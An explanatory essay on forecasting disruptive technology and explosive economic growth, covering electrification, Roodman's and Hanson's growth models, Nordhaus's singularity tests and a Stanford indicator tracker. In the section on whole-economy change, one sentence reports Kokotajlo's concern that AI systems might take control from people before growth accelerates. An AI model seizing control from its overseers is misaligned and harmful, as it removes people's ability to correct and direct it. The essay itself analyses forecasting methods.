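# Forecasting disruptive technological change from economic statistics and from direct measures of technical progress

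## What is being forecast, and which evidence bears on it

Technology forecasting tries to estimate when a technology will reach some level of performance or use, and how that will affect firms or whole economies. Its hardest questions concern abrupt change, and artificial intelligence (AI) now raises most of them. Forecasters use two kinds of evidence. Indirect indicators measure a technology's effects or the conditions around it, through statistics such as output, productivity, interest rates or patent counts. Direct indicators measure the technology itself, such as the speed of a processor, the price of a unit of power, or the share of a fixed set of tasks that a program completes.

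A ministry that wants to retrain workers needs warning some years before a technological change, but most economic statistics record a change after it has happened. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched a set of AI statistics, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, said, "We cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators of AI's effects" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Measurements of the technology are usually available sooner, but they don't show whether anyone will use it or how much will change if they do.

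Sources use the word "direct" differently. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* describes its series, which include output growth and interest rates, as "direct measures of economic impact". These series are indirect indicators in the sense just given, because they measure the economy rather than the technology itself.

### Four different events

People who warn of disruption may have any of four events in mind, and the first two are easiest to see on a graph with a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by ten. Many measures of technology grow exponentially, which means they multiply by the same factor in each equal period. A quantity that doubles every *d* years will be 2^(t/d) times its present size *t* years from now. (For slow growth, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage rate.) On an ordinary graph,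 such a quantity looks flat for a long time and then seems to shoot upward, even though its growth rate is constant. On a logarithmic scale it appears as a straight line, which is steeper when growth is faster.

A **discontinuity** is a jump off the trend line. Its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate and equals *d* × log₂(new value ÷ value on the old trend), where *d* is the doubling time in years. Suppose a measure of battery performance doubles every two years and a new design comes out at eight times the trend value. Eight is three doublings, so the discontinuity is six years. If the measure had doubled every ten years, the same eightfold jump would be a discontinuity of thirty years.

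A **lasting change in the rate of improvement** bends the trend line without leaving a gap in it. A jump and a bend can both produce a first reading above the old trend, so later readings are needed to tell them apart. After a pure jump, the new line runs parallel to the old one, whereas after a bend the two lines keep moving further apart. Writers often blur the difference. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historians David and Wright (1999) call a decade of faster productivity growth in American factories a "remarkable discontinuity", although they are describing a change of rate.

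**Market disruption**, as the business scholar Clayton Christensen used the phrase, concerns which firms sell a product. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to his study of disk drives. When an innovation raised capacity or recording density, which customers already paid for, the established firms led and kept their position. Newcomers led when the new drives were smaller, lighter and more rugged but no better on those measures, and the established firms then languished or failed. A disruptive product starts out worse on the accepted measures and sells at first to the bottom of the market, as discount retailers did, or to people who had not bought such a product before, as with the early personal computer.

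A forecaster who plotted only disk capacity would have had no reason to look at the drives that proved disruptive, because they sat below the trend. The usual diagram of the theory, reproduced in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, makes this mistake easy by combining several dimensions of value into one axis marked "performance". Whether a technology is disruptive also depends on the firm. The internet helped mail-order sellers do what they already did, but it undercut shops. Christensen and colleagues complain that popular writers now use "disruption" for any new threat, and some official usage is loose too. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) takes "disruptive" to imply a discontinuity, but the disk drives were disruptive without one.

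**A change in the growth of the whole economy** is a far larger event. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses two ways of defining such a change. The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks of transformative AI as software that would cause a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth if people used it wherever it was profitable. An acceleration from 3 to 30 percent a year, for example, would cut the time the economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, defines a slow transition as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo thinks both definitions rely too heavily on output, because AI systems might take control from people before growth accelerates at all. Someone who waits for the growth figures may therefore wait too long, even if the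 figures are accurate.

### From inputs to output

A technology affects the economy in stages. Money, researchers and, for AI, computing power go into developing it. Then its performance rises or its cost falls, people and firms adopt it, and eventually economic output changes.

| Link | What one can count | Kind of indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Research spending, number of researchers, purchases of computing power; patent filings as a sign of research under way | Indirect |
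| Performance and cost | Speed, price per unit, success on defined tasks | Direct |
| Adoption | Share of workers or firms that use the technology, share of installed capacity | Indirect |
| Output | Economic growth, productivity, wages, the share of income that goes to owners of capital | Indirect |

A leading indicator moves before the event of interest and a lagging indicator moves after it. The same series can do both, depending on the event. Adoption, for example, lags a fall in cost but leads a rise in productivity. Indirect indicators can also lead. Spending on computing power moves before the performance it pays for, and electricity generation can rise early for the same reason. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) are not a step in this sequence, because they can respond to a boom that people merely expect. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, people who expect to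 be much richer want a higher return before they save. The warning from interest rates is therefore only as accurate as savers' forecasts.

Earlier evidence leaves more time to prepare, but more can go wrong between it and the event. Suppose that each link in the chain follows from the one before with an invented probability of 80 percent. A surge of inputs, three steps before a change in output, then leads to that change with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51 percent. Wide adoption, one step before, leads to it with a probability of 80 percent. A forecaster who waits for adoption can therefore be more confident but loses years of preparation.

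### Electric motors in American factories

The electrification of industry shows how the same technology can look early or late depending on which indicator one uses. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) reconstructs this history from engineering journals of the period and later statistical series. Thomas Edison began to sell electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first drove machinery with it in 1883. By 1891 engineers had compared the costs thoroughly. A small steam engine typically burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour and a very large one as little as 1.5, while the efficiency of an electric motor varied little with size. By this direct indicator, electricity was therefore usually cheaper for workshops that needed a little power, while steam remained cheaper for plants that needed a lot.

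Adoption and productivity came much later. The growth rates in the last column follow from Devine's index of output per hour worked.

| Year | Electric motors in factories (thousand horsepower) | Motors' share of power for driving machinery | Yearly growth of output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 16 | under 1% | 2.4% |
| 1899 | 475 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 4,582 | 25% | 1.3% |
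| 1919 | 15,612 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 33,844 | 78% | 5.6% |

In 1899 the shift to electric motors could have looked well under way judging by costs but marginal judging by adoption. By 1919 motors supplied more than half the power, but productivity growth had slowed in every decade of the table. A forecast that extended this trend would have missed the 1920s, when output per hour grew about five times as fast as in the decade before.

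Factories added the most electric motor capacity in the 1920s, so that decade stands out when the horsepower column is plotted on an ordinary scale. A logarithmic scale shows that proportional growth was much faster in the 1890s, when capacity grew thirtyfold, doubling about every two years, compared with about every nine years in the 1920s. But the 1890s rate was not a reliable guide to later growth. Had it continued, factories in 1919 would have had over 400 million horsepower of electric motors, about fourteen times the power from all sources that they actually used to drive machinery.

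Productivity was slow to respond to electric motors because the first ones only replaced the steam engine and drove the same overhead shafts and belts. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let builders put up light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old plants that still worked and that owners could not profitably replace. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after 1914–17. By their account, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

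They also credit causes other than the motor. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to general prices than a decade earlier, and firms were changing how they hired and used workers. A productivity figure combines the effects of all these causes, so besides arriving late, it can't by itself identify the technology responsible. The boom was also concentrated in manufacturing, where total factor productivity rose about 76 percent over the decade, compared with about 22 percent, or some 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole. Growth did accelerate, but by far less than tenfold.

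Economists have long used the history of electric power to explain why computers were slow to raise measured productivity. Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Paul David answered in 1990 with the comparison to electric power. In *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, Pethokoukis (2023) judges that the productivity boom of the 1990s made David look prescient. But forecasters cannot derive a standard delay from this comparison and apply it to any new invention. According to the National Research Council, the Internet took almost three decades to open to commercial use, while DVDs went from 10% to 90% of the home-film market in under five years.

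### Past cases and the case at hand

Forecasters can estimate such a delay by studying the technology itself, including what it costs, what still fails, and what its users would have to rebuild. They can also look at how long the delay was for similar technologies. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called these the internal and external approaches, and forecasters now call them the inside view and the outside view. The outside view starts from a base rate, which is how often or how quickly something happened in a set of comparable cases, called a reference class.

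Kahneman and Tversky thought that people neglect base rates, especially when they know a case in detail. A builder may be right that each possible delay is unlikely and still be wrong about the finishing date. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. Kahneman had seen the problem in a team writing a school curriculum. According to an account in McKinsey Quarterly, he asked a colleague how similar teams had fared, and the colleague roughly estimated that 40 percent had failed and that completion took seven to ten years.

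A forecast can combine the two views. Kahneman and Tversky recommend a value between the average of the reference class and the value that the specifics suggest, and closer to the average when the specifics have predicted poorly in the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that comparable technologies took 30 years on average to reach half their market, that the details of a new one suggest 10 years, and that such details deserve a weight of 0.4. The forecast is then 30 − 0.4 × (30 − 10) = 22 years. Kahneman and Tversky offered this procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had yet tested it systematically.

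The weak point of reference class forecasting is the choice of class. A narrow class contains very few cases, and broadening it adds cases that barely resemble the new one. Kahneman later advised consulting several classes and thinking harder if they disagree (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Reference Class Forecasting*, 2023). Kahneman and Tversky conceded that long-range forecasts always lack directly relevant data, and a forecast of transformative change has little more than the agricultural and industrial revolutions to go on. Some forecasters also extend the term "outside view" to expert opinion or plain distrust of strange claims, but neither is a base rate, so the arguments for using base rates do not apply to them.

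Whichever view a forecaster takes, the answer should be a range. A 90 percent confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value nine times in ten over many uses, though forecasters also use the term loosely for a range they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. Under exponential growth, modest uncertainty about the rate becomes very wide uncertainty about the outcome. If a measure doubles every 1.5 to 3 years (an invented range), it will grow by a factor of about 10 to 100 in ten years. This interval also assumes that the trend continues, so it leaves out the chance of a jump or a bend. People make their intervals too narrow even on simpler questions. This overconfidence in the precision of estimates is one of the two common biases that Kahneman and Tversky set out to correct.

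## Extrapolating the long-run history of economic growth

The agricultural and industrial revolutions are too few to give a base rate, so some forecasters use the whole history of economic growth. They fit a curve to thousands of years of data on population or output and extend it into the future.

### A population forecast for 13 November 2026

In *Science* in 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years and extrapolated it. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit left an error of five and a half years either way. According to *Prediction misses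 the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026), von Foerster did not believe in the date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep population within bounds.

About 8.3 billion people were alive on the day. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), based on United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for 1 July and growth of 0.83 percent a year, or about 190,000 people a day. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower 8.2 billion for July.

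The formula's forecast nevertheless matched world population for more than thirty years, until the 1990s (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). In 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

By then, population growth had been below the rate implied by von Foerster's formula for about a decade. The formula's yearly growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left until late 2026, or 1.9 percent for 1975 and 2.5 percent for 1987. The population figures in Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) show growth of only 1.7 percent in both years. Population had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s, so its level stayed above the curve long after its growth rate had fallen below the formula's. Tests of this kind of trend should compare growth rates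 as well as levels.

### The superexponential equation

Von Foerster and his colleagues let the percentage rate of growth depend on size:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly size affects the percentage growth rate. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is one, an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. Any *B* above zero gives superexponential growth, in which the percentage rate rises as *y* grows.

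It also gives infinity in finite time. Solving the equation from a starting size y₀ yields

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s × B × t

The right-hand side falls linearly with time *t*, so it reaches zero on a definite date. Since y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite, the equation implies that y becomes infinite on that date. The time until then is 1 ÷ (B × present growth rate).

Adding up the doubling times gives the same result. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. With B = 0.55, that factor is about 0.683. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years, and the infinite series adds up to 20 ÷ (1 − 0.683), or about 63 years. The first ten doublings, which make the economy roughly a thousand times larger, take about 62 years.

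The time left before the model predicts infinite output is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so growth becomes ten times as fast as at the start only after nine-tenths of the time has passed. In the illustration, the tenfold acceleration that Cotra uses to define transformative AI would arrive after 57 years, six years before the predicted end point. The path would still count as a slow transition by Christiano's definition, because output would complete a four-year doubling well before its first one-year doubling.

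### Population and ideas

A curve that fits the past deserves more trust if there is a reason for its shape. The economist Michael Kremer offered one in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. For most of history, land limited how much food people could grow, so better technology led to a larger population and left income per person near subsistence. The larger population in turn had more inventors, who produced more ideas. Each idea could help the whole population, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else.

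Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and, Roodman reports, found values of B between about 1.0 and 1.2, depending on the data. In an account for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman extends the argument to an economy that reinvests its output in everything it uses. His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation can add four units to each input instead of one, which takes every input from two to six and output from four to 36. Growth has sped up from fourfold to ninefold per generation, although people reinvest as they did before.

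One link in this loop has weakened since the 1960s. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so extra output no longer added people at the old rate. Roodman puts the peak in world population growth at 2.1 percent a year, in 1968, while Our World in Data (2022) puts it at 2.3 percent. The rate has since fallen by more than half, which is why von Foerster's curve failed. Growth in total output has slowed less because income per person has kept rising. Roodman also thinks output is a better guide than population to a society's capacity to innovate.

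### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman therefore applied the equation to gross world product (GWP), the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. His preferred series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. After 1950 he keeps only one value per decade, plus 2019. Output tends to return to its trend after a boom or slump, and he worried that these short swings in annual data would hide part of the long-run effect of size on growth.

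He also added chance, so that the model could show how far history might stray from the curve:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term represents the superexponential growth described above. The second, with δ, allows for steady depreciation, and the third is a random shock, dW, whose typical size depends on the level of output. Shocks have lasting effects because later growth starts from the resulting level of output. In one simulated history the take-off comes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not come by 5000 CE. Roodman then looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the recorded series most likely, taking each observation as the starting point for the next.

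Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, his model gives 2047 as the median year in which GWP becomes infinite, and a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that it never does. He gives the median a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, which covers only the precision of the median, assuming that the model is right. Using annual figures after 1950, or going back a million years, moved the median to dates between 2041 and 2073. The ancient figures are mostly rough population estimates multiplied by a near-subsistence income, but his checks for errors in them shifted the median by less than a decade. For population alone, the same model gives a median of 2175.

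The record lies close to a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales for both output and years before 2047, but such a chart makes even large errors in the growth rate hard to see. In the table below, the middle column is calculated from Roodman's series. The last column applies his estimates of s and B to the geometric midpoint of output in each period.

| Period | Recorded growth per year | Growth per year under the fitted equation |
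|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 1 to 1500 | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| 1500 to 1820 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 1820 to 1913 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 1973 to 2000 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The equation captures the huge rise in growth over twelve thousand years, which no constant rate could do. But it is wrong by a factor of about two or more in several periods, and recorded growth was highest between 1950 and 1973. Roodman found the same weakness with a stricter test, fitting the model only to the data before each date and then checking the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, while the four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. He concludes that 19th-century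 growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

At the output of 2019, the fitted equation implies growth of about 7 percent a year, but the economy grew by about 3 percent. Because the model predicts growth from the level of output alone, its forecast begins with an immediate acceleration that had not happened. Keeping B at 0.55 but starting from 3 percent growth gives a wait of 1 ÷ (0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, which moves the predicted date from 2047 to 2080.

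The acceleration has not come since then either. On a smooth path to infinity in 2047, output in 2026 would be about 68 percent higher than in 2019, after average growth of nearly 8 percent a year. Actual growth has been far lower. The world economy shrank in the pandemic year of 2020, and even steady growth of 3 percent a year would have added only 23 percent. A model with random shocks can allow for a few bad years, but these follow three decades of low readings.

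Roodman takes the equation's infinite output as a sign that it omits something that becomes important as growth speeds up, not as a literal forecast. For instance, new inventions take time to spread, and people change how much they invest when their circumstances change. The economy also depends on natural resources and a limited flow of energy. When he added a resource that production uses up, simulated output took off and then collapsed. His conclusions are less specific than the projected date. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects some kind of economic explosion, with AI as its most plausible cause. He also thinks the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory implies, and that it could shrink sharply as well as grow rapidly.

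### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson explains the acceleration differently. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he treats history as a few long periods, or modes, of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. A new way of producing things starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows at its own faster rate, so total growth hardly changes until the new part rivals the old one in size. Hanson's preferred version has three modes.

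| Mode | Time for output to double | When the mode became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The late date for industry comes from the way Hanson combines the modes. He lets each new mode either replace the old one or work alongside it, and estimates which fits better. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so that transition was sharp. Industry and farming complemented each other, which made the change gradual. His curve misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best simple superexponential curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's curve has more adjustable parameters, so it would be expected to fit somewhat better.

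To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will resemble earlier ones. Each transition in the preferred version cut the doubling time by a factor of more than a hundred. Another cut of that size would leave the world economy doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, gives doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. To estimate when the next transition will come, he assumes that modes last until they have multiplied output by similar amounts. The simpler version then gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, while the preferred one gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper. In a summary quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he writes that if growth does come in modes, and if the next transition is like the old ones, then a dramatic change within a century is hard to rule out.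 The abstract of another version of Hanson's paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

Even that may be generous, because the forecast rests on so few transitions. One of the three speed-ups behind the figure of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is the step from growth in animal brains to growth in the human population, and brain size is not a measure of output. Hanson's preferred curve gives industry and farming equal weight in 2020, which implies growth halfway between their two rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. Both his curve and Roodman's predicted much faster growth around 2020 than the world had.

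The two accounts differ most in how much warning we would get. If Roodman's equation holds, economic statistics will show the change coming, because growth must pass through 5 and 10 percent a year on its way to 30. On Hanson's account, the growth rate may stay flat until shortly before the transition. A hypothetical new sector that made up one millionth of the economy and doubled every two weeks would need twenty doublings, or 40 weeks, to match everything else, and for most of that time it would be invisible in world output. The whole economy could then double within a year without first having doubled over four years, which would not meet Christiano's definition of a slow transition. Someone who takes this account seriously should look for small activities that are growing unusually fast. Hanson did this for the industrial mode, noting that the number of scientific journals had doubled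 about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

### One law or a few accelerations

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that, from the start of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy. He found very little support for it. Growth certainly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend that had been under way for millennia. The data from before that time are mostly too poor to settle the question. For example, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The best-grounded series that Garfinkel examined are weak evidence against the claim. He also suspects that Kremer's model overstates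 how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, namely that the growth rate is proportional to size (B = 1). Any B above zero makes growth superexponential and sends the curve to infinity in finite time, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. He also objected that neither Garfinkel nor most other writers specify how large and how independent the deviations from a proposed curve should be. Without that specification, nearly any curve can be said to fit, because any mismatch can be attributed to the error term.

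He is right about the mathematics, but a forecaster also needs to know when growth would become infinite. Starting from 3 percent a year, that would take 33 years if B is 1, 61 years if it is 0.55, and more than 300 if it is 0.1. Knowing only that B is above zero is therefore little help in forecasting this century. It also doesn't show that growth accelerated steadily through history. A single jump around 1800 would also produce a positive B when one fits the equation to the whole series, because growth would be low while the economy was small and high once it was large. Steady acceleration before the jump would distinguish the two accounts. When Garfinkel fitted population data that stopped in 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes 1 but includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result, given the quality of the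 data.

Roodman's strongest statistical result is a test that firmly rejects a constant growth rate over the past twelve thousand years. But it does not rule out the alternative that, as Garfinkel notes, is still plausible, which is a step up in the growth rate.

Christiano defended the smooth law in the same discussion. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, since a 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 could erase the apparent acceleration. But they also provide some of the best evidence against the law, because growth in that period was so slow. After 1500, where the data are better, growth rose over several centuries, and a series of separate exponentials fits that rise poorly. He added that such a series needs more parameters, so a good fit should count for less. Garfinkel answered that a transition can last a few centuries,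 and that American crops such as maize and potatoes may have given the Old World's population a one-off boost after 1500.

The two sides disagree less about the forecast than about the history. Roodman grants that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that these may all be over. But he doesn't think an episodic past makes an explosion less likely, since Hanson's forecast assumes such a past and is more extreme than his own. Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect an explosion than many people suppose, and that we know very little about growth before modern times. Christiano's own reading of the record is "maybe, maybe not", which he considers a large change of view for anyone who had assumed that the future would resemble the past few decades.

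### Two centuries of steady growth

The best evidence against further acceleration comes from the countries that already use the most advanced technology. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, with very little change in the trend, which has multiplied income nearly thirtyfold. If American income per person had followed an equation with B = 0.55, its growth rate would have risen about sixfold over that time. World output did accelerate, but partly because poorer countries were catching up, and that effect ends once they have caught up.

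Population projections also suggest slower economic growth. Statistics Times expects world population growth to fall to 0.5 percent a year by 2046 and turn negative by 2084, while the Census Bureau expects population to peak in 2092. If output per person keeps growing at its past rate in the leading countries and other countries catch up with them, world economic growth should settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. Roodman calls this the reasonable inside view and wrote his paper to test it.

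Roodman's main objection to assuming steady growth is theoretical. In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, growth is steady because the model assumes that labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. When Roodman let output affect every input, steady growth almost never occurred, and the simulated economy either exploded or decayed. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that population growth keeps the growth of leading economies steady. But American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at the same pace. Economists therefore lack a theory of steady growth as simple as their theory of accelerating growth, even though steady growth is far better measured.

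Each further advance also takes more research effort than it used to. In Roodman's illustrative economy, this alone would not remove the tendency to explode unless the parameter for how quickly research gets harder were about three times as large as American data for 1930 to 2015 suggest. That result assumes that extra output still leads to extra people, but falling fertility has undone much of this link. AI could restore it. If machines could do the work of researchers, an economy could use its output to build more of them, whatever happened to the birth rate.

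Forecasters need evidence about the technology itself to tell whether that is happening, but the long-run record can keep them from treating the past two centuries as the only possible pattern. Suppose, with invented weights, that a forecaster gives 90 percent to continued steady growth, with no chance of an explosion, and 10 percent to a superexponential model with even odds of an explosion by 2047. The forecaster's overall probability of an explosion by then is 5 percent.

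## Checking current economic statistics for a break

A transformation already under way should affect some economic statistics before it changes total output much. Forecasters can work out which series should move and in which direction, then compare recent values with earlier ones. This needs only a few decades of good data from one country, so it avoids the guesswork in ancient population figures. But with so few decades of data, it is hard to tell a new trend from a run of good years.

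### Nordhaus's six tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) derives such tests from a growth model with two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers, software and eventually intelligent machines). The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms replace one input with the other as their relative costs change. If it is above one, firms spend a rising share of their budgets on the input that is getting cheaper. Information capital then dominates production, and because the economy can produce more of it, growth speeds up without limit. If the elasticity is below one, labour limits production, and further improvements in computing eventually stop adding to growth.

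In a draft of the paper, Nordhaus (2017) simulates an economy with a constant labour force, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades and then "goes off the charts after about 70 years". He defines the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which the simulated economy reaches when about 80 percent of income goes to capital. He also applies six tests to American data that end between 2012 and 2015.

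| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one, with no reliable way to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then a slowdown to 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
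| Capital stock growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, mostly in software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth that the accounts miss | No broad surge in the industries that use information technology | Negative |

For the two tests with positive results, Nordhaus extended each trend to estimate when it would reach the level associated with explosive growth. Capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", though in the published version he calls this conclusion tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warnings.

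The two dates are weaker evidence than the table. They assume that each share keeps rising at its past pace, but the hypothesis being tested is that change will speed up. In the simulation, growth went from ordinary to explosive within a lifetime. Nordhaus says "the data speak softly if at all" on the elasticity, which determines whether growth in the model becomes explosive at all. A technology could also raise the elasticity. Computers that only calculate are poor substitutes for most workers, whatever they cost, but later machines might be better substitutes.

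At least one of the negative results may not count against a singularity either. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which now maintains a successor to his tests, left this test out because the ratio of capital to output could move either way. The ratio might rise at first, if machines multiply before they raise output much, but it would eventually fall as each unit of capital produced more.

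### The Takeoff Tracker

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests (productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share) and added output, interest rates, energy use and other series, for a total of 12 American indicators. It first published them as the Takeoff Tracker and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) gives the method, which treats every indicator alike:

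1. Convert the series so that a rise points towards transformation. Shares become log-odds, the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder, because a share cannot go above 100 percent.
2. Fit a straight-line trend to the data from about 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of a high or low value to persist into the next period.
3. Simulate many artificial histories from that fitted model and refit the trend to each, so that the result reflects uncertainty about the trend itself.
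4. From each refitted model, simulate values after 2019. Centre these on the trend's value in 2010, as if the trend had gone flat that year.
5. Compare the actual one-year average with the range of simulated one-year averages.

A value at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations counts as contradictory evidence, and one between the 20th and 80th as neutral. A value from the 80th up to the 95th percentile counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence.

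| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
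| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) scored seven indicators as neutral and three as mild in May. The only change from the earlier month was the real interest rate, which moved from neutral to mild. The lab did not see decisive evidence of a transformation in either month.

Capital's share scores as strong evidence of explosive growth while growth itself scores as neutral, mostly because of the fourth step. Suppose that capital's share keeps rising by 0.2 points a year, the slower of the two rates that Nordhaus found. By 2026 it will be 3.2 points above its 2010 level. Suppose also that the simulated values have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is an invented figure, and ignore the log-odds. The threshold for strong evidence is then about 2.5 points above the 2010 level, so the share passes it without leaving its old trend.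 If the simulated values were centred on that trend extended to 2026, the same share would be in the middle of their range and score as neutral.

Growth rates swing widely from year to year, so the simulated range is wide, and they do not accumulate past gains as a share does. If output normally grows by 2.5 percent a year, and the simulations again have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, growth must average about 3.8 percent over a year to count as mild evidence of a break and 5 percent to count as strong evidence.

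The lab chose the flat comparison so that a persistent rise would count as evidence. That is reasonable for a gradual transformation that began before 2019. But "strong" then describes how far a series is above its 2010 level, so a forecaster looking for a recent break should also compare the series with its extended trend. Capital's share can also rise for other reasons. Nordhaus mentions housing and measurement problems, and firms can replace workers with machines that are only slightly cheaper, which moves income to capital but adds little to output.

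Counting scores is also inconclusive. If all 12 series had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, each would have a 20 percent chance of scoring mild or strong, so we would expect two or three to do so by chance. Six did in July, but several of them measure nearly the same thing, and the two strong ones were already rising, so the excess is weak evidence of any change since 2019.

### How long a change takes to show

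A neutral score for productivity would be reassuring if the test could be relied on to notice an acceleration. Its ability to do so is called statistical power. Suppose that a forecaster knows the old average growth rate exactly and that yearly deviations from it are independent. The number of years of new data needed is then approximately

years = 7.85 × (standard deviation ÷ gain in growth)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². With this factor, the test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time and detects a real change 80 percent of the time. The table shows the result for three assumed standard deviations, with 1.5 points as the central case.

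| Lasting gain in yearly growth | Standard deviation 1.0 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 31 years | 71 years | 126 years |
| 1 point | 8 years | 18 years | 31 years |
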